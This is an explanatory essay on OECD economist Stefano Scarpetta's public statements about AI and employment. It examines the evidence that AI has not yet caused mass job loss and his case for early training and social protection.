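# Stefano Scarpetta's public statements on AI, jobs and labour-market policy

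## Scarpetta's role at the OECD and the terms he uses

Stefano Scarpetta, an Italian economist, became Chief Economist of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on 1 April 2026, after thirteen years directing its work on employment, labour and social affairs. The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares data and advises governments. Scarpetta has spoken often about artificial intelligence (AI) and work in both posts. He argues that AI has not yet caused mass job loss, that governments should prepare before it does, and that workers need training, social protection and rules on how employers use the technology.

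The OECD's notice of his appointment outlines his career. He took degrees at the University of Rome and the London School of Economics and a doctorate at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris, and joined the OECD in 1991. From 2002 to 2006 he was labour market adviser and lead economist at the World Bank. He then returned to the OECD's Economics Department, ran a division that studied individual countries, and moved to senior posts in the employment directorate, which he led from 2013. An older OECD profile, *Stefano Scarpetta, Director, Directorate of Employment, Labour and Social Affairs*, lists research on the sources of economic growth, population ageing, and how competition between firms affects productivity and jobs. He came to AI as an economist of growth and employment, and his staff turned to computer scientists for judgements of what AI can do.

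According to the OECD's *Stefano Scarpetta*, his profile from those years, the directorship covered migration, health, skills, gender and inequality as well as jobs, and included carrying out the Secretary-General's priorities in those fields. AI was one of many subjects he dealt with. As Chief Economist, he heads the Economics Department, serves as the OECD's finance deputy at the G20 and G7, and is the Secretary-General's spokesperson on economic issues, according to his current OECD profile. Journalists now ask him different questions; when the Costa Rican newspaper El Financiero interviewed him in October 2026, it first asked about a possible bubble in AI investment (El Financiero's *Economista jefe de la OCDE*).

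### Whose words they are

Press reports tend not to distinguish Scarpetta's statements from the OECD's. The 2023 edition of the Employment Outlook, the OECD's yearly report on labour markets, dealt largely with AI. The news agency AFP covered its launch that July in a story republished by TRENDS MENA as *OECD urges wealthy nations to prepare for 'AI revolution' impact*. The story combines claims from the report with claims from an editorial by Scarpetta, including his remark that "the potential for substitution remains significant".

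Scarpetta wrote the editorial in the OECD (2023) volume, "Beyond the hype on AI – early signs of divides in the labour market", and Treu (2024), in an Italian study of work and AI, cites him as its author. The volume's foreword describes the report as the joint work of the directorate's staff and names lead authors for each chapter, including Andrew Green for the one on AI and jobs. It lists Scarpetta as one of four managers who gave "extensive comments". Since he commented on the report at length and signed its editorial, he presumably accepts its main conclusions, but it would be wrong to attribute every estimate in it to him.

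Scarpetta's jointly written work falls somewhere in between. *Gli interventi pubblici per governare gli impatti dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta, 2025) sets out the OECD's thinking on AI and labour policy for Italian readers. It draws heavily on the 2023 Outlook, for which Angelica Salvi Del Pero was a lead author of two chapters. Both authors are responsible for the whole text, and outsiders can't tell who drafted which sentence. Scarpetta is less closely tied to the contents of the *Handbook on Labour Markets in Transition* (Carcillo and Scarpetta, 2024), which he co-edited, because an editor is responsible for a book's design more than for each contributor's argument.

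Interviews come closest to Scarpetta's own words. The earliest one here is Adecco Group's *Do New Technologies Cause Unemployment?*, which the staffing company published in July 2017. Scarpetta also spoke to the Journal of International Affairs in *The Future of Work*. El Financiero printed an extract in Spanish. 冯 (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* on the business news site Yicai, reports in Chinese his remarks at the December 2026 launch of the Economic Outlook, the OECD's regular report on the world economy. Editors and translators have handled all this wording, so the substance is more reliable than the exact phrasing. The same is true of the printed description of the OECD podcast *What can governments do to be ready for the future of work?*, which is a producer's summary of his view.

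A similar distinction applies to his slides. In *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* (Scarpetta, 2023), a presentation to Italy's culture ministry, he used charts from the 2023 Outlook under short headings. The headings are his message to that audience, but his staff produced the data.

The July 2026 Employment Outlook came out after Scarpetta had left the directorate for a new post, and the OECD (2026) again credits the directorate's staff. That Outlook and the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, a December 2026 brief on new surveys of employers and workers, can be used to check his claims but are not statements by him. The June 2026 Economic Outlook, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered for Fortune in *OECD warns of 'scarring effects,' recession scenarios*, does carry an editorial under his name.

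| Date | Occasion | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2017 | Adecco Group website | Interview |
| Undated, while director | Journal of International Affairs | Interview |
| Undated, while director | OECD podcast on the future of work | Recorded interview |
| July 2023 | Employment Outlook 2023 | Signed editorial |
| 19 September 2023 | Italian culture ministry | Slide presentation |
| December 2024 | Handbook on labour markets in transition | Co-edited book |
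| 2025 | Italian book on AI and the labour market | Co-written chapter |
| 3 June 2026 | Economic Outlook | Signed editorial |
| 8 October 2026 | El Financiero, during an OECD productivity forum in Costa Rica | Interview |
| 4 December 2026 | Launch of the Economic Outlook | Press conference |

The OECD's formal disclaimers leave Scarpetta some room to speak freely on these occasions. *The Future of Work* (2019) carries the usual notice that the Secretary-General takes responsibility for the text and that its opinions need not match the official views of member countries. A notice on another episode of the podcast series, *How to survive the jobs shakeout?*, attributes the opinions in all episodes to the people interviewed. In practice, though, a senior official of an intergovernmental body, and especially a spokesperson, works within positions that its members and its head have agreed. If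 Scarpetta disagreed with one of them, he would normally argue against it internally.

That makes his silences hard to interpret. If he doesn't mention taxing robots in an interview on AI and jobs, he may oppose the idea, he may like it but know that member governments are split, or the interviewer may not have asked. Statements he repeats over years and to different audiences are much better evidence of his views.

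### One accounts clerk, several meanings of "at risk"

Much of the confusion about AI and employment comes from treating several measurements as one. An accounts clerk might key in supplier invoices, match each one to a purchase order, reconcile the bank statement every month, chase late payers, and explain to a manager why a figure looks odd. Each of these is a task. The clerk's job is all of these tasks together, and her occupation is all the jobs with roughly the same set of tasks.

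Green's chapter, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, analyses work task by task, following a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In that model, a firm replaces a worker in a task when a machine can do it and costs less. If software takes over keying in invoices, for example, a clerk loses that task but still has a job, though perhaps a different one.

Estimates of how many jobs are at risk from automation can differ several times over depending on whether they classify occupations or individual workers. In a 2017 interview with the Adecco Group, Scarpetta discussed a well-known forecast by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at risk over twenty years. Frey and Osborne had classified whole professions, but the OECD applied their forecasts to individual workers because people in the same profession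 do very different tasks. One accounts clerk may only key in invoices while another spends half the week on the phone to suppliers. Using this approach, Scarpetta said, about 8–10% of jobs were at risk, and another 20–25% would remain but with profoundly changed tasks.

Exposure to AI is the degree to which AI can in theory perform the tasks of an occupation. OECD staff measured it using scores by the researchers Felten, Raj and Seamans, who tracked progress in different applications of AI. They used crowd-sourced judgements to link each application to the abilities that occupations require, as listed in O*NET, a US government database. AI had advanced most in ordering information, memorising, and comparing things quickly, all of which an accounts clerk does with invoices. The scores do not measure whether AI will replace workers or help them do more, so the clerk's occupation would score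 the same whether software that matches invoices left her with nothing to do or let her handle twice as many accounts.

The scores also reflect AI progress between 2010 and 2015, so in late 2026 they are a poor guide to how well current systems can do bookkeeping. OECD staff noted that when researchers repeated the exercise for large language models in 2023, highly paid and highly educated occupations were still the most exposed. The ranking of occupations may therefore be more reliable today than the estimated levels of exposure.

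High risk of automation is a different measure. For a study in 2021, the OECD economists Lassébie and Quintini asked AI experts how easily AI, robots and other technologies could perform each of about 100 skills and abilities. An occupation is classed as high-risk when more than 25 of these are easy to automate, according to *OECD: 27% of jobs at high risk from AI*, a summary by the European trade union confederation CESI. This is a fairly low threshold, because an occupation such as accounts clerk could count as high-risk even if most of the skills and abilities it requires were hard to automate.

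Occupations can rank in nearly opposite order on the two measures. Managers are among the most exposed to AI but among the least likely to see their work automated, because their jobs also need many skills that machines lack. Farm labourers are barely exposed to AI, yet farming is in the high-risk group when other machines are counted too. In their chapter, Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta write that highly skilled occupations are the most exposed to AI, while less skilled ones remain the most at risk of automation. The OECD's often-quoted figure of 27% is the share of employment in occupations at high risk of automation. It is not a forecast of jobs lost, and it is not comparable with the 8–10% figure from 2017, which is based on individual workers' jobs.

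Displacement means that people lose work because a technology has taken over their tasks. It is an event, whereas the other two terms are estimates of what could happen. Displacement need not involve dismissals. The clerk's employer might move her to another job, or wait until a colleague retires and leave the post empty. Green's chapter describes a Canadian car-parts maker that began using AI software to cut metal moulds and reduced its workforce gradually through planned retirements. A count of layoffs would not include a young person who might have applied for one of those posts.

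If the clerk does lose her job and finds another after four months, she is part of frictional unemployment during that time, which means she is between jobs. Frictional unemployment rises when more people have to change jobs or when each change takes longer, and it can rise while total employment holds steady. Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta see a danger of such a rise because AI is advancing fast and leaves labour markets little time to adjust.

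### Three effects on employment

OECD staff add up three effects to work out how automating tasks changes the number of jobs in an economy. The displacement effect lowers the demand for labour because machines do work that people did. The productivity effect raises it because automation cuts costs and therefore prices, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the work that machines have not taken over. The reinstatement effect is the demand for labour in new tasks. In the warehouse example in Green's chapter, self-moving shelves reduce the need for people who walk to them. If the savings bring in more orders, the firm hires packers and forklift drivers. It also needs someone to maintain the shelves, which is a new task.

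Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger. In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeping firm whose only cost is clerks' time gets free software that cuts the hours needed per client by 30%. To keep the same number of clerks busy, the firm needs 1/0.7 times as many clients, or about 43% more. Whether it gets them depends on how far prices fall and how strongly customers respond. Economists call that response the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price.

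If the firm passes on the whole saving, its price drops by 30%. With a constant elasticity of demand *e*, total hours of work change by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7⁻ᵉ, so employment doesn't fall if *e* is at least 1. If the firm keeps half the saving as profit, the price drops by only 15% and the required elasticity rises to about 2.2, which few businesses could count on. OECD staff are interested in competition policy because firms under competitive pressure pass on more of what they save.

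Green's chapter cites the economist James Bessen, who argues that the first price cuts from a new technology can bring in many customers while later ones bring in few. On that view, employment in an industry could grow for years under automation and then shrink, so early job growth would not rule out a later decline.

The reinstatement effect is the hardest to forecast because it concerns work that nobody has yet described. Exposure scores don't capture it because they are based on the tasks people do today. There is some reason for optimism in the finding by the economist David Autor and colleagues that most current employment in the United States is in job specialties introduced after 1940. But OECD staff also note that economists think this effect is small compared with the other two, and the staff call for more research. The new tasks also may not go to the workers whose old tasks were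 automated. A firm that automates its invoices may need someone to check the system's errors and someone to maintain it, and the clerk could plausibly learn to check errors much sooner than to maintain the system.

The chapter also allows for AI that makes a worker faster at everything she does. Economists used to treat this as their standard account of technology. Green gives it little weight because it implies that labour demand should almost never fall, so a model built on it could hardly detect the harm that people fear from AI.

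## The claim that AI has not yet caused mass job loss

Scarpetta's claim is only about total employment up to the day he speaks, and it is not a forecast. The most exact wording is in the 2025 chapter, where Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta write that the data so far show no significant negative effect of AI on aggregate employment. In the same sentence, they warn that the risk of automation remains important. These statements would still be compatible with thousands of translators having already lost their work to AI, or with total employment falling in 2028.

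### From the 2017 forecasts to the 2025 chapter

In 2017 Scarpetta told the Adecco Group that about 8–10% of jobs were at risk, correcting Frey and Osborne's forecast of 47%. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had not yet reached most workplaces, so nobody could look for its effects there.

In July 2023, Scarpetta and the OECD's Secretary-General launched that year's Employment Outlook with a set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (Cormann and Scarpetta, 2023). One chart was headed "There is little evidence of significant employment effects of AI so far". A heading two slides later was "But there are risks to employment".

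His editorial in the Outlook attributed the lack of job losses to how firms were using AI. According to AFP's report in Digital Journal, *World job market on brink of ‘AI revolution’*, he wrote that large firms accounted for most AI use, that they were still experimenting, and that many seemed reluctant to replace staff. He then wrote that the potential for substitution "remains significant", raising fears of lower wages and job losses. His explanation makes the finding less reassuring, because a firm that is still trying out a technology has little reason to cut staff and may act differently once it knows the technology works. That September, he presented charts from the same Outlook at Italy's culture ministry.

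The evidence was thin and already rather old. Most of the statistical studies that Green reviewed in the OECD chapter on AI and jobs covered 2010 to 2018. Economists had compared American states, local labour markets or occupations with more and less exposure to AI, and had found no statistically significant fall in employment where exposure was higher. This could mean that AI had no effect, or that its effect was too small to detect. The second possibility was serious because a US Census Bureau survey had found that only 3.2% of firms used AI between 2016 and 2018.

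Researchers who looked at narrower groups did find losses. Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms more exposed to AI posted fewer vacancies for jobs that did not require AI skills. Grennan and Michaely found that stock analysts were more likely to leave the profession if there was more public data on the companies they covered, which made their work easier for AI to do. According to Green's chapter, only these two studies tried to separate the displacement effect from the productivity effect, and displacement was larger in both. Total employment may have held up because firms were also hiring people with AI skills.

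The OECD also had evidence from employers themselves. In early 2022 it surveyed about 5,300 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most firms that had adopted AI said it had not changed their number of employees. Slightly more reported a decrease than an increase, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so these employers were describing older kinds of AI.

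Workers were much less calm. The OECD announced at the launch that three in five worried about losing their job entirely to AI within ten years, and Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta add that two in five expected AI to lower wages in their sector. The launch slide on job loss lists answers from "not worried at all" to "extremely worried", so the three in five may well include people who were only slightly worried. Workers and employers could both be right, because the workers were thinking about the next ten years while the employers were describing what had already happened.

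When Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta repeated the claim in 2025, they relied on the 2023 Outlook. Yet they also wrote that generative AI had been used in only a few sectors two years earlier and was now changing work in almost every field. They were therefore judging the 2025 labour market by results that predated this change. The claim may have been true in 2025, but the chapter gives little reason to believe it.

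### How the OECD arrived at 27%

Scarpetta usually mentions the lack of job losses alongside a much more alarming figure, the 27% of employment in occupations at the highest risk of automation. Many readers will take that figure as a forecast. The OECD's press release made it easier to misread by introducing it with the words "Taking the effect of AI into account", as though it mainly measured AI's effect.

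OECD staff used Lassébie and Quintini's ranking of occupations, which is based on experts' ratings of skills, to calculate the share of each country's workers who were in the highest-risk occupations in 2019. The average across the OECD countries in the sample was 27%. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had the highest shares, and Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden the lowest. Lassébie and Quintini reported 28% because their average included some countries outside the OECD.

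This calculation does not take timing or cost into account. The experts judged what technology could do, but a firm must also consider what it costs and whether it works well enough to justify reorganising a department. The 27% also includes the effects of robots and other machines, which the researchers could rarely separate from those of AI.

In an earlier OECD study that Green's chapter cites, Georgieff and Milanez found that employment in occupations at high risk of automation had grown more slowly than in other occupations but had not fallen. If that pattern continued, a country could have 27% of its workers in high-risk occupations and never see a net loss of those jobs, although people starting out would find fewer openings in them.

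The figure could also understate what technology can do, because the experts gave their ratings in 2021 and AI systems can now do much that was beyond them then. Experts surveyed today might put many more occupations in the highest-risk group, but a government still could not tell from their ratings how many people would lose their jobs or when.

### Newer data in 2026

The June 2026 Economic Outlook gave the claim stronger support. Lichtenberg quotes its finding that, "at the industry level", firms' use of AI had produced "no signs of widespread labour displacement". He attributes the sentence to the report, not to Scarpetta's editorial. In most economies, vacancies had grown more in the industries most exposed to AI than in other industries over the year to April 2026. OECD staff thought a shortage of digital skills was holding back adoption.

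The words "at the industry level" matter because total vacancies can rise even as some kinds of job disappear. If a bank advertised 40 trainee posts last year and 45 data engineer posts this year, its vacancies have risen by an eighth, but trainees have nothing to apply for. Growing vacancies are good evidence against a general collapse in banks' demand for labour, but they can't show who is getting the jobs.

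General employment figures also showed no mass job loss, in the usual sense of the term. The OECD (2026) counted a record 670 million people in work across its member countries in May 2026, with unemployment at 4.9%. The unemployment rate had been at or below 5% for more than four years, a period covering almost all the time ChatGPT had been publicly available.

Scarpetta himself was by then talking about distribution as well as totals. El Financiero describes him in October as distant from apocalyptic visions but aware of a scenario in which AI makes the world's inequalities worse. People must always check, he told the newspaper, whether the technology is good for humans. (The article, dated 8 October, places the forum he was attending on 6 and 7 November. The reporter met him on its first day, so the month is almost certainly a slip for October.)

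In the same interview he warned of a financial risk from AI investment. He said big technology companies had until recently paid for most of this investment out of their own revenue but had since borrowed heavily, and that prices could adjust if some $1.3 trillion of investment by 2028 or 2029 failed to earn what markets expected. A slump of that kind would presumably lead to job losses. A count of layoffs would not distinguish losses caused by disappointing returns on AI from those caused by AI replacing workers.

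The OECD's second round of surveys, also in 2026, was far larger than the first, with over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers in a wider range of sectors. The OECD's December brief, which covers 14 countries, concludes that the results do not point to widespread job displacement and that few firms say AI played a major role in staff cuts. *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that gives the number of countries as 13, says that 39% of employers that used AI had taken on more staff over the past year. It also says that 11% of them had reduced their workforce, compared with 12% of employers that did not use AI.

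The 39% figure does not prove that AI created jobs. Growing companies have money to spend on new software, so growth may lead to adoption rather than the reverse. The figure is also a share of employers, so it doesn't measure the net change in jobs. If ten small firms each hire two people and one large firm sheds 500, ten of the eleven firms have grown, but there are 480 fewer jobs overall. This matters because the OECD brief identifies workers at large employers as one of the groups at greater risk.

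In the 2026 survey, about 71% of employers using AI thought it would not affect their headcount over the next year, Kommersant reports. Among workers, 8% knew of AI-related cuts at their own employer, and 16% seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year. The 16% cannot be compared with the three in five from 2022, because the earlier question asked about a decade.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Firm Data on AI*, a separate survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years. Low adoption, an earlier explanation for the lack of job losses, does not account for this result, because 69 per cent of the firms used AI. Nine in ten executives also reported no effect on productivity,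 which suggests that many firms had adopted AI without yet changing much about how they worked. The executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

### Losses that a total can hide

Large job losses in a small group of occupations barely change total employment. Suppose a country has 1,000 jobs, 50 of them in occupations where AI does much of the work. If a fifth of those 50 jobs disappear, the country loses 10 jobs, or 1% of the total. The other 950 jobs need to grow by only about 1.05% to make up the difference, which a healthy economy can manage in a year or two. Total employment is then back where it started, even though the affected occupations have lost jobs on a scale comparable to a depression.

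*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses monthly Danish payroll records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. Adopters tend to be larger than other firms, so the economists compared each firm with its own earlier employment trend. Adopters fell further below their trend than non-adopters did, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and was mostly in occupations exposed to AI. But the shrinking firms employed too few people to affect total employment in Denmark. Industries exposed to AI did lose jobs, though the economists attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption.

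One Danish finding doesn't fit well with the OECD's new survey. In Denmark, the whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, but according to the OECD brief, people who work for large employers are at more risk. The Danish finding is based on payroll records and the OECD's on employers' answers in fourteen countries, and it remains unclear which firms cut most.

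If firms adjust by hiring less, those who suffer are people looking for work, who are disproportionately young. The 2026 OECD survey supports this. Of the employers that linked staff reductions to AI, 38% had only frozen hiring, 28% had only dismissed people and 31% had done both, according to Kommersant. About seven in ten had therefore frozen hiring. Among the same employers, 47% said beginners had suffered more than experienced staff.

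The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to peers in less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers had stayed stable. The losses clustered in occupations where AI automates tasks and were much less evident where it mainly assists people. Excluding technology firms did not change the result, nor did excluding jobs that people can do from home. The same researchers put the gap at 19% in an August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement...*.

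The Stanford economists and Scarpetta do not disagree about total employment. A relative decline of 16% does not mean that 16% of these young people are out of work, because some will have found jobs in less exposed occupations, and part of the gap could come from growth in the comparison group.

OECD staff have been more reluctant to blame AI. In *Young people, labour markets and AI*, an OECD recording from August 2026, Stéphane Carcillo, head of the organisation's jobs and income division, discusses why young people, especially graduates, are doing worse than the rest of the workforce. The OECD's position in the recording is that current evidence does not show that AI is responsible. The decline began before large language models became common, and young people always suffer early in a slowdown because many have temporary contracts or little experience.

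This is a good argument against treating AI as the sole cause, but a weaker one against AI having made things worse since 2022. A general slowdown should hurt young people in all kinds of jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young people in occupations more and less exposed to AI while allowing for shocks to individual firms. A slowdown could explain their result without AI only if it happened to hit the exposed occupations hardest. That is possible, perhaps partly because of tighter budgets for software projects, but excluding technology firms should then have reduced the gap. By December, the OECD's own brief listed early-career workers among those for whom AI appears to pose a larger risk. On balance, AI seems likely to have already deprived some young people of a first job, though how many is very uncertain.

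### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Journalists often contrast such warnings with the OECD's findings. Lichtenberg, for instance, presents the June 2026 result as a rebuttal to a wave of warnings earlier that year, including one from Anthropic about white-collar work.

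Scarpetta's claim rebuts very little of what Amodei said, because Amodei was predicting what would happen to one group of workers by 2030, while Scarpetta is describing what has happened so far across the whole workforce. If entry-level white-collar jobs made up 5% of employment, losing half of them would cut total employment by 2.5%. The remaining jobs would have to grow by about 0.5% a year for five years to offset that loss. Growth of about that size is plausible, since the OECD expects total employment to grow by 0.3% in 2026 and 0.6% in 2027. Amodei could therefore be entirely right even if total employment has not fallen by 2030.

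The effect on total employment depends heavily on how many jobs are entry-level white-collar ones. If they were 15% of employment and half were lost, other jobs would have to grow by about 1.7% a year to keep total employment from falling, and the damage would be very noticeable. Amodei's forecast would then also imply falling total employment, unless new kinds of work appeared quickly.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected a milder effect. They predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Even a cut as small as 0.7% would shrink a group with 5% of the jobs by 14% if it all fell on that group.

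## Why he wants governments to act early, with training and social protection

Scarpetta argues that governments should act early because AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did, evidence of its effects on jobs arrives late, training and laws take years, and governments can still influence the outcome. His case does not depend on a forecast like Amodei's. He makes these points in separate interviews and articles, and some have much better support than others.

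### Acting before the evidence arrives

Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta write that AI has progressed far faster than earlier technologies and has surprised even specialists. It can also do non-routine mental work, and they expect it to reach every occupation and sector, whereas robots mainly affected manufacturing. That breadth makes it harder for workers to adjust. A welder who lost his job to a robot could look for work in a warehouse or an office, but an accounts clerk who loses hers to AI may find that every other firm in town is buying the same software.

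However, people lose jobs when employers reorganise work, and employers have changed much more slowly than the technology. The OECD's December 2026 Economic Outlook reported that fewer than 10% of individuals used AI every day and that most firms with AI had yet to reorganise around it, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Governments have therefore had more time than the 2025 chapter implies, though nobody knows how much is left.

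According to the published description of Scarpetta's OECD podcast on the future of work, governments need to act now because those that wait to see exactly how technology is changing the economy will "always be too late". The wording is the producer's, but later events support it. Most of the research behind Scarpetta's 2023 claims covered 2010 to 2018, so a ministry relying on it would have learned nothing about ChatGPT.

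Better data could shorten the delay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly payroll records to find a decline in employment among young workers less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, includes a draft resolution calling on governments to monitor AI's effects on jobs, wages and skills. But even monthly records show job losses only after they happen, and a retraining course that starts then may last a year.

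Training is slow to show results. An OECD survey of adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries, published in December 2024, found no general improvement in literacy, numeracy or problem-solving since the previous round. Scarpetta discussed skills that month with Karin Kimbrough, LinkedIn's chief economist, on the OECD education podcast *What skills are needed for the AI and green jobs era* (2024). A listener's account, *SECOND ORIGINAL BLOG POST* (2025), quotes him as saying that "we seem to be stagnating" in giving people the right skills, "even foundation skills". Laws are slow too. The EU AI Act was still a proposal when Scarpetta cited it in July 2023, and it became law in 2024.

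His belief that policy can change the outcome is clearest in his 2023 OECD editorial. He warned against "technological determinism", the idea that technology shapes society and never the reverse. Paraphrasing the economist David Autor, he wrote that people should ask what they want AI to do for them instead of what it can do. He thought AI's advance at work would bring many benefits and did not want to halt it.

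Governments control schools, taxes and labour law. But most have little say over what AI systems can do or cost, and employers decide whether to use AI to help staff or replace them. If Scarpetta is wrong and policy makes no difference to how many jobs AI eliminates, training would do less good than he hopes, but unemployment benefits would still help the people who lost their jobs. The case for social protection therefore depends less on his view of technology than the case for steering AI does.

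In the 2023 editorial, Scarpetta called for "urgent action" to ensure that AI is used responsibly and in a trustworthy way at work. He recommended training and social dialogue (consultation and bargaining between employers and workers) to help people adapt, and he saw an "urgent need" for action on privacy, safety, fairness and labour rights. He did not cite coming mass unemployment as a reason for governments to hurry.

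### How speed can raise unemployment

The 2025 chapter warns that rapid progress could raise frictional unemployment, but it gives no numbers. When conditions are steady, the number of unemployed people is roughly the number who lose their jobs each month multiplied by the number of months they take to find new ones.

The following figures are hypothetical and not Scarpetta's. If 0.5% of the workforce loses a job each month and people need three months to find another, 1.5% of the workforce is unemployed at any time. If AI doubles the monthly losses to 1%, unemployment rises to 3%. The search will probably take longer too, because more people are competing for vacancies that fit their skills less well. If it takes four months, unemployment reaches 4%, even though everyone who lost a job may eventually find work.

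The same arithmetic is a reason to train people while they still have jobs. If a quarter of those who lose their jobs need a six-month course before they can start looking for work, the average time out of work rises from four months to five and a half, and the share of the workforce without work rises from 4% to 5.5%. If they had taken the course in the evenings or during paid hours before losing their jobs, that share would have stayed at 4%.

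All this depends on how fast jobs are lost. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects AI to take over jobs a few tasks at a time, which would cause long insecurity rather than sudden mass redundancy. It cites a projection by the German Institute for Employment Research that AI could reshape or eliminate 1.6 million jobs in Germany over fifteen years. Even if all of these jobs disappeared, at a steady pace about 9,000 people a month would lose their jobs, or 0.02% of Germany's roughly 46 million workers. If each of them took four months to find new work, unemployment would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice in the national figures.

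Scarpetta stresses speed but does not estimate it. He could still be right that governments should act early if losses as large as those in the hypothetical example are merely possible, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But that also depends on what early action would cost, which he does not say.

### The risk of training people for the wrong jobs

Governments that train people before knowing which jobs will grow may train them for the wrong ones. Kimbrough acknowledged this difficulty on the education podcast where, by the listener's account, she described people struggling to learn skills for jobs that may not exist in five years.

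Scarpetta would begin with skills that are useful in almost any job. When the host asked which skill would most help people succeed in ten years, he chose foundation skills, because people without them struggle to learn anything else. He also said that people "must learn how to learn" and can no longer finish studying before they start work. *Skills in the AI Age*, a July 2026 report by OECD staff, similarly concluded that people need a wide range of skills, including foundational ones, according to MLex's *Governments must help workers better adapt to changes in AI age* (2026).

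Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta want public bodies, companies and unions to work together to forecast which more specific skills employers will need. They criticise existing programmes for focusing on digital skills and the skills needed to build AI. They write that few cover communication, creativity, critical thinking or teamwork, which they consider distinctly human and strongly complementary to AI.

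The figures support part of this criticism. Scarpetta's post on the OECD's education blog, *Charting the Path in an AI-Powered Workforce*, reports that the share of online vacancies listing skills in developing or adapting AI rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 0.4% in 2022, on average across 14 countries. Demand grew quickly but remained so low that if a national campaign had retrained office workers as AI developers, most of them would not have found a job in the field.

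The advice to teach creativity is riskier. Karamanli's draft resolution lists cultural and creative work among the areas most exposed to generative AI. Exposure doesn't mean the jobs will disappear, but a government that treated creativity as safe from AI could be making the mistake Scarpetta wants to avoid. Critical thinking is probably a safer skill to teach, because someone has to decide whether to trust what an AI system produces.

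Foundation skills are a good thing for schools to teach, but they are less help to a 50-year-old accounts clerk who needs a job next spring. She may already read and count well, but she lacks knowledge of a particular trade that is hiring. Forecasts could help her if employers already see a shortage coming, but they will be poor at predicting jobs that nobody has thought of yet. Scarpetta's proposals would therefore reduce the risk of choosing the wrong training without removing it.

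### Years of warnings without mass job loss

Sceptics can also point out that Scarpetta has spent years urging governments to prepare, while employment has kept growing. He was already calling for a combination of skill, labour and social policies in an interview with the Journal of International Affairs, probably from the late 2010s. Sceptics can argue that if the danger were real, mass job losses should have come by now.

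This is unfair to what he said. In that interview he told the journal that there was no evidence of what the economist John Maynard Keynes called technological unemployment, where machines save labour faster than the economy finds new uses for it. The description of his OECD podcast also calls massive unemployment caused by technology unlikely. In the interview he was concerned about changes he thought had already happened. Middle-skilled routine jobs were disappearing while jobs at the top and bottom grew, and wages had stagnated in many countries. A worker who loses a middle-skilled job and finds a worse one is not counted as unemployed, but retraining might have helped her.

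But if Scarpetta never predicted mass job loss, its absence doesn't show that the warnings were premature. He does not give a date by which he expects trouble, or a level of unemployment at which governments should spend more. Without either, a finance minister can't tell how much preparation is enough, or whether "act now" in 2026 means anything more than it did in the podcast.

The OECD's latest wording is also milder. According to Xinhua, staff advised policymakers in the December 2026 Economic Outlook to "stand ready" to support people changing jobs. That could mean drafting a scheme and waiting, whereas the podcast description calls for action now. The two are consistent only if governments immediately start slow work such as improving adult education, and keep emergency income support in reserve. This is probably the most sensible reading of Scarpetta's position, though he has not put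 it that way.

### Who gets training and what they need to learn

In their chapter, Salvi Del Pero and Scarpetta single out low-skilled workers, older workers and employees of small and medium-sized firms, who tend to have weaker digital skills but receive less training at work. This gap matters more because low-skilled workers are among those for whom AI appears to pose a larger risk, according to the December 2026 brief by OECD staff.

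In September 2023, Scarpetta showed Italy's culture ministry a chart in which more vulnerable workers took part in less training. Low-skilled workers trained less than highly skilled workers, people in jobs at high risk of automation less than those in jobs at low risk, and temporary or self-employed workers less than permanent full-time employees. On the same slide, he noted that six in ten adults lacked basic computer skills, and that only 60% of Italian firms with ten or more employees offered their staff continuing training, compared with an OECD average of 75%.

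Italy's problem may be worse than the 60% suggests. The figure leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are very common in Italy and rarely have a training budget. It also counts a company that sends three managers on a course the same as one that trains its whole staff. The Parliament Magazine's *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* also names Italy among the countries that may struggle most to prepare workers, because it has adopted digital technology more slowly and faces higher automation risks.

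Scarpetta said on the education podcast that surveys showed lack of time was one of the main barriers to training, and he suggested using AI to condense general courses into shorter ones aimed at each worker's needs. Kimbrough proposed courses of four or five hours that people could combine. Such short courses seem plausible for learning a new invoicing program but much less so for literacy. The listener who wrote up the episode doubted that anyone could learn adaptability in a brief course.

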